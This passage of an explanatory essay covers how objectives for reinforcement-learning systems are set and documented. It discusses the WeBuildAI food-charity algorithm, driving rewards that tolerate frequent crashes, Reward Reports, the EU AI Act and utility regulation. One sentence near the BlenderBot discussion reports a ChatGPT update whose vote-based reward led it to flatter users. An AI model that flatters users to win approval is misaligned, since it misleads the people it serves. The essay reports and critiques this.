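Their example is a self-driving car that earns 10 for a safe trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A car that crashes on one trip in ten earns 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4 on average, so it ranks above a parked car under this reward. Most people would prefer the parked car. If their preferences match the reward's ranking on the other five of the six pairs, the score is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67.

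Muslimani and colleagues asked 11 RL practitioners to choose between pairs of rewards for the food-and-water task. They picked the reward that trained better agents 65 per cent of the time without help, 93 per cent with the score, and 95 per cent with the score and a chart.

The practitioners believed a domain expert had produced the ranking, but the researchers had calculated it from the task's own measure of success, so it was perfectly consistent. The experiment is good evidence that engineers can use a clear ranking, but it did not test whether bike riders or hospital managers can supply one. Muslimani and colleagues leave cases with several experts, who might disagree, to future work.

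### A food charity's algorithm

In *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) asked real people, and the people disagreed. The researchers worked for a year with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity that matches surplus food with organisations such as food pantries and finds volunteers to deliver it. A fifth of the recipient organisations had been getting 70 per cent of the donations, partly because staff tended to think of recipients they had used recently.

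The algorithm that came out of this work ranks the possible recipients of one donation at a time. It is not RL, because it neither learns by trial and error nor plans ahead. Its designers still had to decide how to weigh the needs of poor neighbourhoods against volunteers' driving time, much as the people running a bike scheme have to weigh the needs of outlying districts against truck costs.

The 23 participants (one of them a couple) represented donors, recipient organisations, volunteers and the charity's staff. In the first session, each answered 40 to 50 questions, choosing each time which of two invented recipients should get the donation. The recipients differed in travel time, the number of people they served, how much they had received lately, and the poverty, income and access to fresh food in their area.

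A program then fitted a formula to each person's choices:

score of a recipient = β₁ × travel time + β₂ × poverty rate + …

If a participant keeps choosing a distant recipient in a poor area over a nearby one in a richer area, the model fitted to their choices gives poverty a large weight and travel time a small one. Participants could also write a scoring rule themselves. Of the 15 who completed all the sessions, ten preferred the fitted model and five preferred the rule they had written. In the Padua bike model, by contrast, researchers chose the fairness weight β.

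For each donation, every participant's model ranks the available recipients, and the Borda rule combines the rankings. If there are m recipients, each model gives m − 1 points to the recipient it ranks first, m − 2 to the second, and so on down to zero. The recipient with the most points overall is listed first.

Lee and colleagues ran the algorithm on 1,760 donations that the charity had already allocated in 2018.

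| Measure | Staff decisions | Collective algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Gini index of donations, from 0 to 100 | 68 | 42 |
| Donations to the half of recipients who got least | About 5% | About 20% |
| Median poverty rate in the recipient's area | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

The algorithm gave more to poorer areas without longer drives. It also made the distribution more equal, but that is little evidence of the vote's value, because choosing recipients at random lowered the Gini index further, to 32. Not returning to the same few organisations was enough to make the distribution more equal. The shift towards poorer areas is better evidence, because neither random choice nor the staff's decisions favoured them. Still, a single designer with sensible weights might have done as well, and Lee and colleagues did not test one. They used past records, so they also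 could not tell whether volunteers would have signed up for the new trips. They planned to test the system in the field next.

The charity also learned from the process. Staff had assumed that volunteers cared most about short drives, but some volunteers gave recipients' needs just as much weight. Staff also discovered that they disagreed about whether to favour larger organisations.

All the participants said the charity's openness to different groups made them see the algorithm as fairer and trust it more. They were volunteers, though, and were talking to the researchers who had built the algorithm. One volunteer driver came to trust the charity less after seeing how little weight its staff gave to poverty and access to food.

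### What the voting rule decides

Combining the models required another choice that could change who gets the food. Suppose five models have equal votes, and three rank the recipients A, B, C while the other two rank them B, C, A.

| Recipient | First choices | Borda points | Borda points if C is closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| B | 2 | 7 | 2 |
| C | 0 | 2 | – |

A majority prefers A to B, but B wins under the Borda rule because nobody ranks it last. If C is closed that afternoon, A wins instead, even though C had no chance of winning and no one has changed their mind about A or B. Lee and colleagues chose the Borda rule because it is simple and holds up well when the models contain errors. Participants liked it too, but several found it hard to think of an alternative, so their approval is weak evidence for the rule.

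Votes can also have different weights. All but one participant thought the groups should have unequal influence, and on average they gave 46 per cent to the staff, 24 per cent to recipient organisations, 19 per cent to volunteers and 11 per cent to donors. Members of a group share its votes equally. With three employees and eight recipient organisations, one employee's vote therefore has about the same weight as the votes of five recipient organisations. One reason to favour the staff is that they see the whole operation, but this weighting gives the most influence to the people whose habits the algorithm was supposed to correct.

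Lee and colleagues argue that participants could hardly manipulate the result, because each model affects many unpredictable decisions. This is less convincing for a characteristic that never changes. A pantry with 500 clients that puts a high weight on size improves its chances of receiving every donation.

### Who gets asked, and how

The people who eat the food had no direct say. Lee and colleagues explain that the charity had no contact details for these clients, who generally knew nothing about how the deliveries worked. Staff at the recipient organisations spoke for them. The participants had volunteered in response to an email, and all but one were white. Taking part required four or five sessions, and eight of the 23 dropped out because their schedules or jobs changed. Lee and colleagues intended to recruit more widely, including clients, but anyone who works irregular shifts or has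 no reliable phone would find it hard to join such a process.

Robertson and colleagues interviewed 27 parents and community members about systems that assign children to schools using families' ranked lists. They conclude that the way a system lets people state their preferences determines their opportunities to take part. For example, a family that wants a better local school cannot express that by ranking the existing ones.

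The way people are asked also affects the priorities they express. One of the charity's employees put most weight on poverty and income when she wrote a rule, but on practical matters such as travel time when she compared specific recipients. She eventually chose the model based on her comparisons because she found it more realistic. Another participant chose his written rule because he thought that policy should follow from principles, even though the rule correctly predicted only 76 per cent of his later choices and his learned model predicted 90 per cent. A designer who had used only one method would have recorded only one set of priorities.

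*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) treats this instability as something researchers can influence. It describes experiments meant to lead people to state their preferences in the form a learning algorithm assumes. Participants learn the rewards in a simulated delivery game, then compare routes, and the analysis drops any answer of "can't tell". This makes sense in a game with a known reward. In a dispute over bus routes or bikes, however, training people to answer in a particular way could change the priorities the exercise was supposed to record, and "can't tell" might be a resident's considered opinion.

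### From stated wishes to a reward

Designers may repeat the mistake that Booth's participants made if they ask people which of two immediate outcomes is better and turn the answers into rewards for an RL agent. Muslimani's method avoids this by asking people to compare whole runs. A bike scheme could show residents two full weeks of service instead of two deliveries, though a week is harder to take in.

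Some recent work includes people's preferences in the reward itself. *Optimizing Fairness in Production Planning* (2025) describes an RL scheduler for factory work. Its reward sums three human-factor scores at each step and adds a fairness score once the schedule is complete. Like the Gini index, the fairness score measures only how equally the schedule suits the workers, so someone has to weigh it against the other scores. In *Participatory Algorithmic Management*, Lee, Nigam and colleagues study the earlier step of finding out what workers want. They interviewed 25 shift workers who were using a scheduling tool to rank or compare their options, to see how well such answers could represent workers' well-being.

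Designers can also take objectives from public rules. *REALISM* bases its goals for scooter companies on Chicago's regulations, which require a minimum number of vehicles in priority areas. A city government has a better claim to speak for residents than a few volunteers do, but designers still have to translate its rules into numbers. *REALISM* counts only recorded trips as demand, so it leaves out unserved riders, as bike operators' records do.

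### Dispatchers, control rooms and households

At 412 Food Rescue, a dispatcher would still make the final decision, from a list of 12 recommendations with reasons. Nearly all the participants wanted this, because dispatchers know things that are not in the data. One employee said she would not base her decision on how the different groups had ranked a recipient, but might use the rankings to choose between two similar recipients. If her colleagues felt the same, participants would have less influence in practice than in the test, where the algorithm allocated every donation. But a dispatcher may handle more than 100 donations on a busy day. Google's operators found a steady stream of recommendations tiring, and a tired dispatcher may just accept the first recommendation on the list.

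Fuxjäger and colleagues propose a grid assistant that would let control-room engineers set its priorities by adjusting α, which balances switching against redispatching. On one difficult summer day in their simulation, a plan with α at 0.5 needed about 60 per cent less redispatching than a redispatching-only plan and about 80 per cent less switching than a switching-only plan. The researchers expect the best setting to vary with the day, the type of congestion and the operator's preference. The charity's experience suggests that an engineer might choose one value of α as a matter of principle and another when comparing two plans for tomorrow. Researchers could run a trial in which they ask engineers to choose α in both ways, then record which plan the engineers follow during a shift.

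Surveys about automatic heating or car charging face the same difficulty. Someone may agree that software should delay charging whenever the street's transformer is overloaded, then override the delay on the first evening they need the car. A more informative survey would describe a particular evening, with the battery half full and a long drive at seven the next morning, and ask what the household would accept. It would also have to state the terms, such as a payment, a guaranteed minimum charge or a button to cancel the delay, because a household that accepts the delay with a cancel button may refuse it without one.

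## What designers' documents and the law record

Interviews show what people want from a system, but many objectives are already written down. Research papers publish reward formulas, cities attach conditions to permits, and EU law will require some developers to document what their software optimises. Anyone can calculate what these documents imply, but finding out whether people follow them requires other evidence.

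### How many crashes a driving reward allows

*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* reviews 19 publications on automated driving and analyses ten of them in detail. Its simplest test compares a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that never leaves its parking space. Almost anyone would prefer the parked car. The comparison was possible for nine of the ten reward functions, and seven of those gave the crash a higher score.

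Most of these seven reward functions give points for speed or progress at every step, so half a journey adds more to the score than the crash subtracts. One gives a point for each metre travelled towards the destination and, as the review describes it, subtracts 0.00002 points for the worst possible collision damage, which is equivalent to a fiftieth of a millimetre of progress.

The other two rewards rank the parked car above the crash, so the researchers calculated how often a car could crash before parking scored higher than driving. If p is the chance of a successful trip, the two options score the same when

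G(parked) = p × G(success) + (1 − p) × G(crash)

Here G is the undiscounted total reward for a trip. In one of the two publications, a car has to get through an intersection. The reward function subtracts 0.01 every 0.2 seconds, adds 1 if the car gets across and subtracts 10 if it collides.

| Outcome | Time | Time penalty | Other reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gets across | 4 seconds | −0.2 | 1 | 0.8 |
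| Crashes halfway | 2 seconds | −0.1 | −10 | −10.1 |
| Never moves | 20 seconds (the limit) | −1 | 0 | −1 |

Solving for p gives 9.1/10.9, or about 0.835. Driving therefore scores higher than staying put unless the car crashes on more than about one crossing in six. Each crossing is roughly 20 metres long, so this allows a collision every 110 metres.

The result also depends on the time limit, because a car that never moves collects penalties until time runs out. The same publication set a 60-second limit for intersections with blocked views. If a successful crossing still takes four seconds, the motionless car scores −3, and driving scores higher even if the car crashes on one crossing in three. With the 20-second limit, the designers would have to raise the collision penalty from 10 to about 9 million to allow only one crash in 100,000 kilometres.

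The strictest of the nine rewards allows a crash every 1.02 kilometres. The researchers estimate that this is 2,000 times the crash rate of drunk American drivers aged 16 or 17. One line of their published calculation omits the speed-dependent part of the penalty, but the final figure includes it.

Engineers have a reason to keep crash penalties low. An untrained agent crashes constantly, so a heavy penalty may teach it never to move. The researchers suggest starting with a low penalty and raising it to its true value as the car improves, but someone must first decide what that value is. The review covers research projects, one of them set in a racing video game, so it is evidence of how researchers write objectives, not of the objectives used in commercial cars.

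Thirteen of the 19 publications also rewarded driving habits instead of results. One penalised every lane change, which would discourage a car from moving away from an erratic pedestrian.

Only one of the ten publications fully described its reward, discount factor, time step and conditions for ending a trip. For the other nine, the reviewers had to write to the researchers. A resident would probably find it even harder to get these details from a company.

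### Reward Reports

Gilbert's group proposed Reward Reports in 2022 to record this kind of information and keep it up to date. The 2023 version has a template with 26 entries in six sections. In one hypothetical example, Caltrans, California's transport department, uses software called Project Flow to smooth traffic at a highway exit near Oakland and Berkeley. A central agent recommends speeds and lanes to connected self-driving cars.

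| Section | What the operator records | Entry in the imagined case |
|---|---|---|
| System details | Who runs the system, since when, and whom to contact | Caltrans, on trial from January 2021 |
| Optimisation intent | The goal, what the reward measures, what staff only monitor, and known failures | Fewer stop-and-go waves; staff also monitor congestion |
| Institutional interface | Who is affected and how they can object | Two cities can contest the results every six weeks |
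| Implementation | The reward's design, data, algorithm and limitations | Speed, safe gaps and avoiding collisions |
| Evaluation | Tests and the standard the system must meet | Simulation, then comparison with earlier traffic |
| System maintenance | When to revise the report, and a log of changes | Every six weeks, or after a collision |

At each step, the imagined agent receives:

reward = 25 − |25 − v| − 0.1 × Σ max(1 − h, 0)

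Here v is the speed of the traffic in metres per second, and h is the gap in seconds between each controlled car and the vehicle ahead. If twenty controlled cars each follow half a second behind another vehicle, the penalty is 20 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 1, the same as for traffic moving 1 metre per second too slowly. A collision ends the simulation and forfeits later rewards, which discourages the most dangerous driving. But a council that saw this formula could still object that it penalises tailgating too lightly, and propose a different number.

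A Reward Report differs from other machine learning documentation mainly in its log of changes. In the Project Flow example, Caltrans reports in April that the system is holding back diesel vehicles near the exit. The agencies decide to monitor the problem but leave the reward unchanged. Ten weeks later, residents of nearby Emeryville complain about diesel vehicles on their streets. Officials consult the log, identify the cause and set up a taskforce, which has until the second regular meeting to recommend changes.

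The log makes the cause easier to find, but it does not prevent the harm, because nobody had decided in advance how large a drop in diesel traffic would require action. The report is also inconsistent about which log entry first recorded the problem. If its designers can make this mistake in a short invented case, a busy operator could easily make it too.

MovieLens, a film recommendation site that the University of Minnesota has run since 1997, is a real system. Its software learns to predict ratings and does not plan ahead, but its engineers have retrained and redesigned it many times. It ranks films by:

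score = 0.9 × predicted-rating rank + 0.1 × popularity rank

Both ranks run from 0 to 1. A film with a rating rank of 0.80 and a popularity rank of 0.90 scores 0.81, so it appears above a less popular film with ranks of 0.85 and 0.10, which scores 0.775. The report says that popularity was added to the formula only in version 4.0, in November 2014. It also notes that the site records when someone rates a film, not when they watch it, which makes it harder to tell how recommendations affect viewing. The entry for performance standards is "N/A".

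The report on BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta released in August 2022, is useful mainly for its gaps. Gilbert and colleagues worked with the chatbot's designers but could not determine how often Meta would retrain the model or which of several goals had priority. The entry on how Meta measured the parts of the reward is blank. Users could vote against individual messages but had no other direct way to contest what the chatbot did.

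The report also questions whether users' votes were a good measure. People reacted positively to only about 4 per cent of messages from the largest version, so the votes may mostly reflect unusually good or bad responses. OpenAI later included similar votes in the reward for the ChatGPT update that flattered users.

Gilbert and colleagues wrote these examples themselves, with help from Meta's staff on one, so the examples cannot show whether a company would record an embarrassing failure or whether residents would read the report. Anyone can contribute to the project's public collection, but it is unclear whether any operator has adopted the template since.

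### What the EU AI Act requires

Reward Reports are voluntary, but the European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act, adopted in 2024, requires some documentation for systems it classes as high-risk. Annex III lists high-risk uses, including use as a safety component in managing road traffic or critical digital infrastructure, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. A part counts as a safety component if it performs a safety function or if its failure would endanger people or property. The Act's introductory notes describe infrastructure safety components more narrowly, as parts that protect the infrastructure but are not necessary for it to function.

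An agent that sets motorway speed limits would probably count as high-risk under the Act, and so might one that switches a power grid to relieve overloaded lines. A grid company could cite the Act's introductory notes to argue that its agent falls outside the high-risk list because it runs the network rather than merely protecting it. The case for exclusion is stronger for software that looks for cheaper cooling settings while separate equipment enforces the safety limits. Most of the Act's high-risk duties do not apply directly to self-driving cars, because the EU regulates vehicles through separate approval rules.

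The Act also exempts a listed system if it poses no significant risk, for example because it only does preparatory work for a human decision. The developer must document why the system is exempt. A grid assistant that recommends actions might qualify at first, but the exemption would become harder to defend if operators began to accept every recommendation.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be accurate, robust and secure. If a system keeps learning in use, the developer must also eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs will influence its future inputs. Suppose a district heating agent underheats an apartment block, and the tenants buy electric heaters. The block then appears to need less heat from the network, so an agent that learns from the new records sends it even less. The developer would have to look for such loops and counteract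 them.

The duty in Article 15 does not cover every problem with a reward. An agent that always cuts off the same district because this saves €16 an hour may be treating it unfairly, even without a feedback loop. The article also leaves unclear whether a frozen policy that engineers replace every month counts as one that keeps learning.

A substantial modification normally requires a new conformity assessment, the check that a system meets the Act's requirements. If the system keeps learning, changes that the developer planned and documented at the first assessment do not require a new one. A heating company could state beforehand that its agent will retrain weekly, keep water temperatures within a certain range and pass a set of tests before each update. If the company later made an unplanned change to the reward, from energy use to cost, it might need a new assessment.

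Without this exception, a company might need a new assessment every week. But developers have an incentive to describe their plans so broadly that almost any later behaviour fits. For infrastructure systems, the developer carries out the assessment itself, without an outside body.

The technical documentation must explain the main design choices and what the developer designed the system to optimise. This resembles the "optimisation intent" section of a Reward Report, but the developer has to show it only to the authorities. Unlike most other high-risk uses, infrastructure systems are also exempt from the Act's requirement that public bodies assess effects on fundamental rights, and from affected people's right to an explanation. Secrecy can protect a power grid from attackers, but it makes it harder for a tenant in a cold apartment to find out what the heating agent was optimising.

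None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to start for Annex III systems in August 2026, but the EU postponed them in a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the amendments took effect on 27 July 2026 and moved the start to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover.

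Bike-sharing probably falls outside the EU AI Act's high-risk rules. Annex III does not mention it, and a truck that moves bikes does not manage road traffic. The rules on employment might still apply, because Annex III includes systems that assign work based on individual behaviour or characteristics. A company that gave its truck drivers routes based on how fast they had worked before could have duties under the Act. Those duties would mainly protect the drivers, so a resident who cannot find a bike would have to rely on the city's contract or permit.

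### Permits and electricity regulation

Cities can use permits to set objectives without seeing a company's software. Chicago requires companies to keep a minimum number of scooters in priority areas and penalizes those that don't. According to *REALISM*, companies must share live data, and the city can suspend a company for up to 30 days or change the number of vehicles it may operate based on its performance.

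*REALISM* simulates the minimum-vehicle rule with records of 629,934 trips with three companies in the summer of 2022. Each company moves half its fleet to priority areas and distributes the rest as it likes. The rule increased the share of demand that the companies met, but improved equity only slightly. The companies' net revenue fell by 2.6, 3.3 and 4.4 per cent.

The study's measure of equity partly explains the small improvement. It compares the number of trips per scooter in each district with the citywide average. Suppose the centre has 100 trips and 50 scooters, while an outer district has 10 trips and 5 scooters. Both have two trips per scooter, so the equity score is perfect. If the permit moves 20 scooters from the centre to the outer district and the number of trips in each stays the same, the ratios become 3.3 and 0.4, and the score falls. A city that added scooters to a neglected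 district to encourage their use would score badly until more people there began to ride.

Electricity regulators also set objectives, usually by combining limits on price with targets for reliability. Ofgem, the energy regulator for Great Britain, adjusts how much revenue local network companies may collect according to how many customers lose power and for how long. A standard measure of reliability is:

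average minutes lost = Σ (customers cut off × minutes) / total customers

On a network with 100,000 customers, a one-hour outage for 1,000 town households and a 20-hour outage for 50 rural households each add 0.6 minutes to the average outage time per customer. A company with one repair crew therefore has a strong incentive to restore the town first. Ofgem also requires companies to compensate individual customers after long outages. If each payment were £100, leaving the 50 rural households without power would cost the company another £5,000. That is a further reason to repair the rural line, but the company could still decide to pay the compensation instead.

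The measure would also be a poor reward for an agent that had to decide whom to cut off. A hospital that uses 4 megawatts may count as one customer, while 4,000 homes that together use the same amount count as 4,000. An hour without power then counts as 60 customer-minutes for the hospital and 240,000 for the homes.

Governments also publish some of the weights they use. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* suggests expressing every effect of a trip in money and notes that the US Department of Transportation valued preventing one death at $11.6 million in 2020. At that value, a one-in-a-million risk of killing someone costs $11.60. People can look up and challenge the government's figure, which they cannot do with a weight that an engineer chose privately.

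### The case for and against publishing rewards

The main argument for publishing a reward function is that it gives people something specific to object to. A driver could challenge the penalty for tailgating in the Project Flow formula, and a safety group could work out that a car may crash on one crossing in six. Without the formula, they would have to wait for bad results and guess at the cause. But an operator would have to publish the discount factor as well as the formula.

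Companies can reply that this work takes time. An operator that followed the Project Flow schedule would review its report eight or nine times a year. Most entries would stay the same between reviews, but a small charity might still have to take staff from its main work. Companies also worry about revealing their methods to competitors. In *REALISM*, the city avoids this by scoring the results of each company's plans without seeing the software that produced them.

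Publishing a reward can also help people exploit it. Bike Angels showed its points to everyone, which helped a few riders profit from station flipping and helped a reporter explain it. Among competing sellers, publishing a pricing policy could keep prices high by showing each seller that its rivals would match a price cut.

Companies can also game the measures they have to report. California requires companies that test self-driving cars to report how far the cars travel between disengagements, which occur when the automated mode switches off or the safety driver takes over. A company could improve this figure by telling its drivers to intervene less often, which might cause more crashes. California also requires these companies to report every collision, so regulators can compare the two figures.

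The strongest objection to publishing a reward is that it may change nothing. Most American bike and scooter programmes already collect data from companies, but few enforce their equity requirements. A resident who proves that a reward neglects their district still needs a city that is able and willing to make the operator change it. In the Project Flow example, the two city governments could contest the system every six weeks, but the residents of Emeryville could only complain.
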